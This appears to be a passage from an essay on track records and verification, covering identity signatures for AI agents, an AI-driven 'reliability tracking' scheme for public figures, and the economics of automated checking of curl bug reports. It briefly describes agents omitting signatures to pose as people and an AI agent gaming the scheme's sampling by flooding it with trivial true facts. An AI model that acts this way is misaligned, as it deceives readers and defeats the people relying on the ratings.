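Signatures like these stop one operator's agent from posing as another's and let a site attach an agent's record to its operator. They don't limit how many identifiers an operator can obtain, and neither does Ethereum's agent registry. An agent can leave out the signature and pretend to be a person, and an operator can change the model behind a key while keeping the same key.

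Operators lose some privacy because a site can connect everything an agent does there to one operator. This may hardly matter to a large company, but it could to someone who runs an agent at home. Lesser-known operators could also lose access if sites admitted only those they had heard of.

One useful approach would let agents have as many identifiers as they need, but connect them all to one operator whose identity or personhood someone has checked. The operator's record would then cover all its agents, and discarding one wouldn't remove its failures. No authority can currently require this on the open internet. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists standards for agent identity among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies need to fill.

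### Track records for public figures

Politicians and commentators already use their real names, so nobody has to find out who owns their accounts. But few people check what they said five years ago. Forethought proposes "reliability tracking", in which AI would check these past statements automatically and show the results in a reader's browser.

The system would collect a person's public statements, pick out specific claims, record their dates, and sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises. A language model would compare the factual claims with primary sources, the predictions with later events, and the promises with what the person did. The system would then combine the scores from these comparisons into a rating for each type of claim. Readers could look at the individual judgements, and the results might show that someone is reliable on one subject but tends to promise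 too much on another.

Forethought estimates that checking one person would cost between a few cents and hundreds of dollars, depending on the number of claims and how thoroughly the model examines them. Checking all 650 members of a parliament at $300 each would cost $195,000. Most readers couldn't afford that, but a newspaper or a foundation could, and everyone could use the results.

A simple accuracy score would reward people for saying only obvious things and for deleting their mistakes. Forethought's "best guess" is to also track who makes interesting claims and who deletes old ones.

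Tracking interesting claims helps against selection only if the system combines it with accuracy. Suppose a commentator makes 90 obvious claims, all true, and ten striking predictions, all false. Separate scores would show someone who is 90% accurate and often says interesting things. The system should report accuracy on the interesting claims alone, which here is zero out of ten. On the day each prediction appears, the system could ask a language model how likely it is and store the answer, so that hindsight doesn't affect which claims count as interesting.

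An AI agent could also exploit the sampling. If an account makes 100 false claims and then automatically posts 10,000 true facts about rainfall and train times, a random sample of 500 of its claims will contain only about five false ones. Giving more weight to claims that many people read would make this much less effective.

Judging predictions by how interesting they are does little to prevent hedging, because "something big is about to happen to the dollar" is interesting and almost impossible to score. Forethought would average over a vague prediction's plausible meanings, which helps if the system scores each meaning separately. The system should also publish the share of predictions that were too vague to score. Otherwise someone could make 200 predictions, 190 of them vague, and get a good rating from the other ten.

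Counting deletions works only if someone saved the statement first, which is more likely for a minister's speech than for posts from an account like the one that seemed to predict the 2014 World Cup final. The count also treats people who delete all their old posts for privacy the same as people who hide failed predictions. If the system has a copy, it could keep scoring a deleted claim, so that deleting it wouldn't improve the person's score. Doing so would override some people's reasonable wish to have old remarks forgotten, and that is easier to justify for a minister than for a private citizen.

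Forethought expects the social problems to be harder than the technical ones. People with bad ratings would have a reason to attack the system, sue its makers or set up a rival system more favorable to them. Forethought recommends publishing the method so others can check it.

### When checking gets cheaper

AI may make records easier to check as well as easier to farm. There is some evidence for this beyond Forethought's estimate. Stenberg reports that AI tools prompted between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl over eight to ten months, and that automated reviewers regularly notice problems that people have missed. Thousands of readers can also rely on a single check, while an operator has to build each false record separately.

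But people still have to verify the results of some automated checks, and thorough checks can be expensive. In May 2026, a scan of curl with Anthropic's Mythos model reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours, curl's security team concluded that one was real, one was an ordinary bug and three were false alarms. AutoGPT's thorough automated review uses eight agents and costs so much that the project runs it only on very small or very large changes.

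Even a cheap and accurate check may not reduce the number of bad submissions. Suppose a fake report costs one cent to produce and earns $5 if the project accepts it. If the check catches 90% of fakes, the sender still makes an average of 49 cents on each one. The check would have to catch more than 99.8% to make faking unprofitable. If senders also had to put down a $1 deposit, which they lost when a project rejected their report, they would lose an average of 41 cents per fake with the same 90% check. But about 85% of the reports curl received in spring 2026 were not confirmed vulnerabilities, so many people who made honest mistakes would also lose their deposits unless the project refunded them.

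Easier checking helps most when there is something definite to check, such as a settled forecast, a reproducible bug or a quotation. It can also let people rely less on old records when judging skill. Galdin and Silbert suggest more short trial contracts, so that employers can learn about workers' abilities on the job. If AI makes the results easy to assess, clients can more readily give a small paid task to someone with no record.
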